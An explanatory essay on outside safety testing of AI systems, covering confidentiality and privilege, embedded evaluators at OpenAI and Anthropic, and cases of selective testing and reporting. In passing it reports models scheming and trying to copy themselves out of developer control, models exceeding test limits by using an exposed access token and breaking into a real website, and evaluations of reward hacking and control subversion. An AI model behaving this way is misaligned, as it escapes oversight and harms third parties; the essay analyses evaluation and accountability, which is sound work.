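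Secret terms make it less risky for a company to refuse approval, because outsiders can hold its silence against it only if they know it has information to withhold. Because both its work and its contract are confidential, a tester bound by the 2025 confidentiality clause could hardly announce that OpenAI had refused approval, and outsiders would simply not see a report.

OpenAI has sometimes volunteered more detail. After outside reviewers commented on its method for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

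### How lawyers keep red-team findings private

A company can also keep test results private by having its lawyers commission the test. Attorney-client privilege, an American legal doctrine, protects confidential communications that lawyers and clients exchange to give or obtain legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain how a company might bring red teaming under this protection.

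Thorough red teaming produces extensive records, which the other side in a lawsuit could use to argue that the company knew about a flaw and failed to fix it. Companies that fear this have a reason not to write their findings down. The best argument for legal privilege is probably that a company may be more willing to look for faults if it can examine its product in confidence.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its chatbot steers customers from some ethnic groups towards worse loans. To make legal privilege more likely to apply, the bank's outside law firm would hire the red team and direct its work. The engagement letter would state that the purpose of the testing is advice on discrimination law, and the report would tie each finding to a legal risk. Only employees who needed the report for their work would receive it. The bank would buy its ordinary performance tests from another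 vendor.

Eichen and colleagues take this two-track approach from litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers, and the court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged. Most courts ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal or commercial, so a company can't protect routine tests just by copying a lawyer into the emails. No court had ruled directly on AI red teaming when Eichen and colleagues wrote. They thought privilege would probably cover tests that lawyers direct to help them give legal advice, but they offered no guarantee.

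The two tracks can produce selective disclosure even if nobody intends it. A company wants legal advice on discrimination, copyright infringement and illegal uses, so those tests go to the private track. That leaves tests of general performance on the business track, which the company is freer to publish. A customer who asks the bank for its test results could receive an accurate report that doesn't cover loans.

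On the other hand, privilege makes it risky to quote selectively from a report. A company can lose the protection by sharing a report, or even a summary of it, with outsiders, and the loss may extend to related documents. Courts are more likely to extend it if the company revealed only the favourable parts. If the bank's sales team quoted one reassuring page, the bank might have to hand over the rest to someone suing it. The same rule also gives companies a reason to stay silent. According to Eichen and colleagues, the safest course is to disclose nothing from the testing to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level.

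Privilege protects the report but not the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can question an engineer about what the chatbot does, even if the engineer learned it only from a privileged report. This helps people already suing the bank but does little for customers deciding whether to trust it. Eichen and colleagues describe what lawyers recommend, so their article is not evidence of how many AI companies run their tests this way.

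### Four assessments inside OpenAI

Under the embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November 2026, testers may describe the restrictions they work under, which the 2025 confidentiality clause did not allow. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, and their terms differ a good deal.

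Transluce has published the fullest account of such an agreement. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test models for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring highly in training by exploiting flaws in how OpenAI measures success). They can use a handful of models, read the models' raw chains of thought, and examine selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and use some of their own tools.

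OpenAI decides whether Transluce sees more, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, so any refusal will now be public. If Transluce reports that OpenAI declined to share the results of a particular deception test, readers will know that those results exist and can reasonably wonder what they show.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can tell the public if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model. If that model deceived its overseers in a test and the released models did not, the public would read only about the released models.

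The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would read about both, because it receives the unredacted findings. It also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives have not resolved, and Transluce can contact it directly. Gujarat's dirtiest factories seem to have cleaned up because their audits went to a regulator that could shut them down. The committee has some influence over OpenAI, but its members sit on the foundation's board and have no duty to tell the public what they learn.

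OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check the people it lets into its systems. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic, and outsiders would learn of it only if Transluce told them.

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. It will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The 2025 publication clause contains no such limit. Apollo may also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

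A limit on the grounds for redaction is only as strong as the definition of confidential information. An unfavourable finding about training usually depends on details that a developer can sincerely regard as trade secrets. Apollo might be able to publish that some training tasks rewarded subversion, but not describe the tasks. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo's judgement, which is still better for them than never hearing of the finding.

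Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation on the speaker's word alone. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that the team turned off a monitoring tool for two weeks, Apollo can look for independent proof, perhaps in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

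There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers misremember things, and a casual remark can look like an official admission in a report. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that embedded testers are best placed to find. Apollo's right to report a refusal partly makes up for this, if Apollo can tell readers enough about the subject to show why the refusal matters.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope. OpenAI intends METR to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR will sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access and resources, and can change them as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's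 models.

Freedom to change direction matters because testers rarely know at the start where the faults are. A tester with a fixed list of experiments can't follow up a strange result unless the client agrees. The scope is still narrow, since METR can say nothing about runs outside the agreement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen an easy run, though. A company that wanted testers to find little would be unlikely to offer its largest run, where new problems seem most likely to turn up.

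Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its answers. Its staff will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Letting the client control diagnostic work like this does little harm, but the work would be weak evidence if OpenAI later cited it to reassure the public.

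### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic had announced its own embedded assessment a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees would get "employee-like access". METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the company's view of the dangers from its models. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

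Anthropic argues that some safety information should stay confidential because it would help malicious users or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. This is a coherent way to reconcile secrecy with scrutiny, but it works only if the outsiders are free to say what they think.

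Anthropic gives METR's staff laptops, desks in its offices, and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site (Сизов, 2026). It encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, model architecture details, and anything covered by attorney-client privilege. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they removed.

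The category for privileged material could let a company withhold its most damaging tests, even under a generous agreement. If Anthropic's lawyers commissioned a red-team exercise to obtain legal advice, its findings would probably fall within that category. Anthropic would also have a legal reason not to show them to METR at all, since sharing a privileged report with an outsider can end the privilege. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used the category this way.

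Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't tell its regulator to leave.

The table sets these terms beside OpenAI's. Payment at Anthropic follows from METR's own policy of taking no money from frontier developers.

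| Decision | What OpenAI controls in its pilots | What its testers control | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agrees a subject with each tester | METR sets its priorities within one training run | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Access | Decides on Transluce's requests for more | Transluce publishes its requests and OpenAI's answers | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
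| Staff | Approves Transluce's assessors | Transluce supplies them | Six METR employees |
| Payment | Covers Transluce's computing costs | Transluce takes no fee | METR takes no fee |
| Publication | Can request redactions; bars Transluce's results on internal-only models | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports and may say how redactions affected them | METR writes the report; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |

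### A redaction right in use

There is already evidence of how Anthropic uses its powers, but not yet of how OpenAI uses its powers in its new pilots. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

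Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company makes its research go faster would be useful to every rival, and faster progress elsewhere might itself be dangerous. But the redactions also prevent other experts from examining the removed evidence and interpreting it themselves. They might well have read it differently, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

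METR also describes Anthropic's redaction right more broadly than Anthropic did. In October, Anthropic referred to narrow categories, but METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, which covers nearly everything a tester inside a company learns. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, since METR could have negotiated this assessment before the embedded arrangement began. If they refer to the same agreement, the categories are broader than Anthropic's description suggested.

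On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagrees with Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic had the same broad right to redact this review, yet the published version includes the threshold finding, which a company determined to suppress bad news would have wanted to remove.

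The two posts suggest that Anthropic used its right to hide evidence but didn't hide an unwelcome conclusion. But there are only two posts, Anthropic had just promised more openness, and the tester doesn't need its money. The posts are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a less confident company hires a red-teaming firm that hopes for another contract.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded assessments are harder to repeat than benchmarks, because anyone who doubts METR's reading of Anthropic's internal records would need Anthropic's permission to see them.

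### What Sam Altman promised

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He did so after Anthropic made a similar promise and OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It said that only embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's could test meaningfully.

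NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the November pilots fall well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews with employees because employees point out what an outsider has missed.

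Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can discuss substantive matters with Apollo's assessors. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. The rule makes it easier for OpenAI to protect its secrets, but it also prevents employees who aren't on the list from raising safety concerns with Apollo in confidence.

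Apollo has objected to the terms. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. If Apollo finds no subversion, the finding will cover only the part of development that OpenAI let it examine, and a press release could easily leave out that qualification.

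OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to obtain formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce's agreement partly supports OpenAI's account of a gradual start, because the two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

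Access to mid-training checkpoints, internal-only models and raw chains of thought is much more than most outside testers had a year earlier. But Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its own access, also says that access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of commitments by AI companies, and Mowshowitz notes that it doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

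GovAI made more specific recommendations in September: embedded assessments should be continuous, and evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate concerns. Transluce's route to the board committee meets the last of these. Apollo will publish two reports from four months of work, which is more often than GovAI's quarterly minimum. However, OpenAI's agreements with fixed end dates are not continuous, and a company that knows when the assessors will leave can postpone a questionable decision until they are gone.

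### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Whether employees talk freely to testers depends on more than the wording of an agreement. In October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the start of the pilots, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

NPR reported that the dismissals raised doubts about OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluations. The three said afterwards that they worried the company was backing away from its promise.

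Korbak worked with outside evaluators, but that doesn't prove OpenAI fired anyone because of that work. To judge whether the dismissals had anything to do with outside testing, an outsider would need to know what the three had done and why OpenAI fired them.

When OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, and called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The published terms support at least the charge of overpromising, though readers may discount the remark because the company had just fired Korbak.

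The dismissals could affect the pilots whatever OpenAI's reasons were. An engineer on Apollo's approved list has just seen the company fire a colleague who dealt with outside evaluators, and may not know why. The cautious choice is to answer only the question asked. Apollo can publicly report when OpenAI refuses an attestation, and Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI declined, but neither can report information that employees chose not to volunteer.

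## Recorded cases of selective testing and reporting in AI

There seems to be no public record of an AI company failing a safety test and then passing by switching testers or changing the pass threshold. In the closest recorded cases, companies showed the best of several results, narrowed what a test covered, tested a version other than the one they released, or withheld results. The evidence ranges from a thousand pages of internal documents to one employee's social media posts, and some of the tests did not measure safety.

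### A weapons scanner whose maker helped write the test

Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. In 2021 it paid the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, to test them. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reconstructs what happened from more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts.

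According to IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, Evolv drafted the scoring sheet and delivered the final version the day before the test. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to the criteria. The NCS4 director in charge thought the sheet was too short and suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in demonstrations. The finished sheet gave marks for working LED lights as well as for detecting weapons.

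NCS4's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Richard Abraham, the Evolv executive who managed the process, called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" in *NCS⁴ and Evolv Express®* and didn't mention the payment. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, a private version of the report gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it had missed in 42 per cent of 24 walkthroughs. An average can easily hide a score like that, since a product with full marks on 19 items and 1.3 on a twentieth would still average 2.9.

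NCS4 denies that Evolv edited the report directly and says it used tracked changes only to collect feedback. Evolv says it never asked for changes to the scores, but IPVM reports that Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 the day before publication whether it could delete a low one. NCS4 kept that score. Evolv also argues that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and it offered customers the private report under a non-disclosure agreement. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason not to name the knives that got through, but a weaker reason to leave out the score of 1.3.

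The two sides dispute the editing, but not that the client had a say over the criteria, which NCS4's own statement describes as "approved by the solution provider". IPVM doesn't report that Evolv had first failed a test elsewhere. The documents are good evidence that the client influenced the criteria of a safety test and that disclosure was selective, but not that the client tried several testers to get a better result.

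After an unfavourable test of a facial recognition system, British police changed its operating threshold, which sets how confident the system must be before it suggests a match, and then reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that a government-commissioned review found in 2024 that the national system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the chiefs undid the change the following month. Nobody altered the test to get a better result, but the police returned to a setting they knew was biased, and the Home Office publicly acknowledged the bias only after more than a year.

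### Meta's 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of trying many options and reporting only one comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena that measures user preference, not safety. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

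Developers can also enter unreleased models under aliases and see the scores privately. To count these entries for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded what the models answered when asked who they were. They attributed 27 private entries to Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

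The Llama 4 model that Meta entered publicly also differed from the one it offered for download. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the platform as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the platform didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". A Meta vice-president denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was openly at odds with Meta by then, but the platform's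 statement supports at least part of his account.

How much a developer gains from private testing is less clear. The estimates differ widely:

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, by simulation | Best of 10 variants (from the paper's summary) | About 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, by simulation | Best of 20 variants (from its main text) | About 50 |
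| Singh and colleagues, on the real platform | Two identical copies of a model | 17 |
| Singh and colleagues, on the real platform | Two versions of a model | 38 |
| Arena | 50 tests, with 3,000 votes | About 11 |

The two simulated figures are inconsistent, since 20 variants should give a larger gain than 10. Arena's *Our response* also objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the simulation's spread of scores, which determines the gain. The simulation is therefore good evidence that picking the best of several scores inflates the result, but poor evidence of the size of that effect.

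In a real test, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replies that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can pick the higher of two noisy scores still gains an advantage. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. More votes reduce the margin, which probably explains much of the difference between this figure and Arena's.

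Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and releasing the better version is normal product development. Arena makes this argument about private testing in general. It says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that the rules have been public since March 2024, and that new votes after release gradually remove the advantage of a lucky score.

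Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own platform. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address what he considered the paper's most interesting point, that developers could quietly drop dozens of entries whose scores would have been informative to the public.

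Arena has since fixed part of the problem. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model's pre-release score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. But developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private entries, for example three at a time.

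The same distinction applies to safety tests. A developer can sensibly send ten versions of a model to a red-teaming firm and release the one with the lowest attack success rate. The published rate will be slightly too low, but a new round of attacks on the chosen version would correct it. If the company released a different version instead, more attacks on the chosen version would not correct the error.

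### The version of o1 that OpenAI tested

OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024 with a system card that reported the model's safety test results. Some readers noticed that, in the card, o1 often did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, concluded that many of the results came from a version of the model other than the one OpenAI released.

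An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon confirmed part of this. Roon wrote that OpenAI had tested for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions, and that the released model was better. Roon wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better. When asked why OpenAI hadn't repeated the tests, Roon said that rapid progress meant the company had to write system cards more often, and that the tests were meant to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

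To certify that a model isn't dangerous, a developer needs to know the most it can do, and testing a checkpoint weaker than the released model underestimates that. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. If the early checkpoint completes 40 per cent and the released model 55 per cent, the company is right to pass the checkpoint but releases a model that is dangerous by its own standard.

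Even so, there is little sign that OpenAI chose the checkpoint to get a pass. The low scores made its new product look bad, and a rushed schedule is enough to explain them. Mowshowitz thought that o1 might have deserved a "medium" risk rating in some areas where OpenAI gave it "low", but would have been surprised if it had deserved a "high" one. He could not work out which results applied to the released model, or whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version. He sent OpenAI his questions and a draft, and had received no substantive reply two days later. Because Roon's posts are an employee's informal explanation, this case is weaker evidence about motive than about what happened.

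The card might have understated o1's abilities for another reason besides the wrong version. METR, which also tested o1, estimated that about 70 per cent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused the tools it had been given. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model had learned in training.

Testing an early checkpoint is often a good idea, and Apollo Research wants outsiders to do more of it, but readers need to know which version produced which result. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, for a model it released a few weeks after the dispute, does explain this. OpenAI ran its red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final checkpoint, and everything else on the final model. The card also states OpenAI's judgement that the earlier results still held because later training had changed the model only slightly,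 so readers can decide whether they agree.

### Bias audits of hiring software

Companies that sell hiring software were buying outside audits before ChatGPT was released. In January 2021 HireVue, known for software that assesses video interviews, announced that the consultancy ORCAA had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, so it provided little evidence about the company's other products.

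In the same year, Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics, which used online games to screen applicants. They checked whether its software met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. They did not check whether the games identified people who would do the job well. Pymetrics had paid for the audit, and some of its staff were co-authors of the paper. In both cases, the main limit was the audit's scope, which a careful reader could discover. Neither case is evidence that a company looked for a lenient auditor.

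Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

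Six months after the law took effect, researchers at Cornell University examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had complied with its disclosure requirement, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The audits those employers published were often hard to find on their websites. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the first six months.

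The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for instance when the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Some of the 373 probably didn't use such software, and others may have ignored the law. Still others may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided that the law didn't apply to them after all. Only employers in this last group would have disclosed selectively, and it is impossible to tell from the counts how many there were, if any.

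In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department.

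The comptroller's review is the closest parallel in AI to Gujarat's back-checks, since two reviewers looked at the same material and one found far more problems. However, the comptroller was checking the city department, not the auditors, and a potential problem in a published summary may be a missing figure rather than a biased tool. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed no AI use or posted no audit. An employer that published a flawed audit therefore gave the city more to object to than one that published nothing.

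The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers prepare for stricter enforcement by having outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing audits, which would keep the lawyers' findings out of public view.

### Developers that chose harder tests or published bad news

Some developers have chosen test settings that make dangerous capabilities easier to detect. In August 2026, OpenAI described tests in which outsiders used its models with lowered safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-5.6 Sol try to hack a simulated network. The filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests were off, and the model had access to the real internet to download tools as an attacker would.

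These settings make a test of dangerous capabilities much more sensitive, because refusals can't hide what a model can do, but they also make the test more dangerous. The institute recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed online. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup didn't work. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

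OpenAI published all this the day after the institute reported its findings to the company. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing, but it had little to gain from silence because the institute published its own account. The post also describes accidents during testing and doesn't report how well the models did on the tests. OpenAI announced that it would review how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. A review is reasonable after such accidents, but it could make sensitive tests harder to arrange.

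The disputed o1 system card also includes two unfavorable results that OpenAI could have left out. Attackers on Gray Swan's public testing platform succeeded somewhat more often against o1 than against the older GPT-4o. Apollo Research found that o1 sometimes schemed when given a strong goal and a suitable opportunity, and in some cases tried to copy itself out of OpenAI's control. Anthropic likewise let METR publish its doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

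A company can thus be strict in one respect and careless in another, even within the same document. These examples all come from two frontier developers whose models are closely scrutinized, so they provide little evidence about, for example, a bank that hires a red-teaming firm to test its chatbot.

### Why nobody can count the cases

Each of these cases became public through access to information that most private engagements don't provide. Evolv's tester belonged to a public university, so IPVM could obtain documents with a freedom-of-information request. Anyone can use Chatbot Arena, so a rival's researchers could collect contests and question the anonymous models. OpenAI had published enough of o1's scores for readers to notice that they looked odd. A New York law required publication, and a comptroller could inspect the department enforcing it. Outsiders have none of this access when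 a bank commissions a private test and files the report.

Published passes alone don't reveal shopping either. Suppose that half of all chatbots are unsafe and that, as in the earlier example, each testing firm passes 20 per cent of unsafe chatbots and 90 per cent of safe ones. If 100 banks each take one test and publish only passes, the public will see about 55 passes, 10 of them for unsafe chatbots. If 66 banks each take up to five tests and stop at the first pass, the public will again see about 55 passes, but 22 will be for unsafe chatbots. To tell the two situations apart, an outsider would need to know how many banks sought a test and how many tests each one bought.

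In auditing, Lennox could study opinion shopping, first in Britain and then in America, because public records there show companies' audit opinions and whether they changed or kept their auditors. AI has no comparable register of testing engagements. Simulations like the one by Dave and colleagues can suggest how a tester's choices, such as whether to publish a benchmark's questions, might affect scores, but they can't supply the counts that such a register would provide.

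GovAI mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an embedded assessment before the evaluators publish their findings. These clauses are a proposal, and no developer is known to have used one. They might persuade a nervous company to accept a deeper test, but the public would not learn that a test had begun unless the evaluators could announce the withdrawal.

The lack of a recorded case of tester-switching is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't do it. Even the testers may not know when it happens. A testing firm that failed the bank's chatbot in March might see a brochure in June saying that a rival had passed it, but a confidentiality clause might prevent the two firms from comparing results.

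## Reporting norms that would expose lenient settings

At least one tester has let companies leave a test without the public finding out. In February 2026 METR began a pilot to assess whether AI agents inside frontier developers could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a participant could exit silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but readers can't tell from that list whether another company joined and then withdrew.

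If METR hadn't published this term, readers couldn't have known from the findings that the list may be incomplete. Similarly, a reader can detect most lenient settings only if the report contains a particular fact.

### A model disclosure for the bank's chatbot

Suppose the bank's red-teaming firm runs the 100 attacks from the earlier example, and the bank announces that its chatbot passed because fewer than 5 per cent succeeded. The hypothetical disclosure below would let a customer see how the bank reached that result.

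| Item | What the report states | Client decision it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Conversation only. The tester asked to attack the account look-up too, and the bank refused. | Leaving out a risky component |
| Version | Build 41. Customers will use build 44, which has a new login dialogue. | Testing one version and releasing another |
| Attempts | 100 attacks, one attempt each, at most ten turns. | Buying too few attempts |
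| Judge | A named AI model, with its instructions attached. Two people read all 100 transcripts and found 14 real failures. At the final threshold the judge counted 4 of them and raised no false alarms. | Choosing a judge or setting that misses failures |
| Threshold | An attack counts as successful at a score of 1.0. The registered plan set 0.7. The bank asked for the change on 11 June, after seeing the first scores. | Raising the threshold: this line reveals it |
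| Results | 30 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, 12 per cent at 0.7, 4 per cent at 1.0. | Publishing only the most favourable rate |
| Registration | The tester lodged its plan with a public register on 4 May, before it had access to the chatbot. | Rewriting the plan afterwards |
| Engagements begun | Two in the past year. The bank ended the first, with another firm, after two weeks in March. That firm wrote no report. | Abandoning a test: this line reveals it |
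| Payment and ties | Fixed fee of $50,000, due whatever the result. One of the testers worked for the bank until last year. | Hiring a tester with a reason to be kind |
| Redactions | The bank removed the wording of two attacks that still work. Nothing it removed affects the conclusions. | Cutting unwelcome findings |

A customer needs both the history of the threshold and the results at other thresholds. If the bank had insisted on 1.0 from the start, the plan would show no change, and the customer could learn only from the 12 per cent rate at 0.7 that the system fails a stricter test. If the report gave the three rates without the history, the customer might think the tester had chosen 1.0 independently.

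Readers can also use the number of attacks to work out how uncertain the rate is. With 4 successes in 100 independent attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. So even at the threshold the bank chose, the test doesn't show that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

I would trust the list of engagements least, because only the bank can write it.

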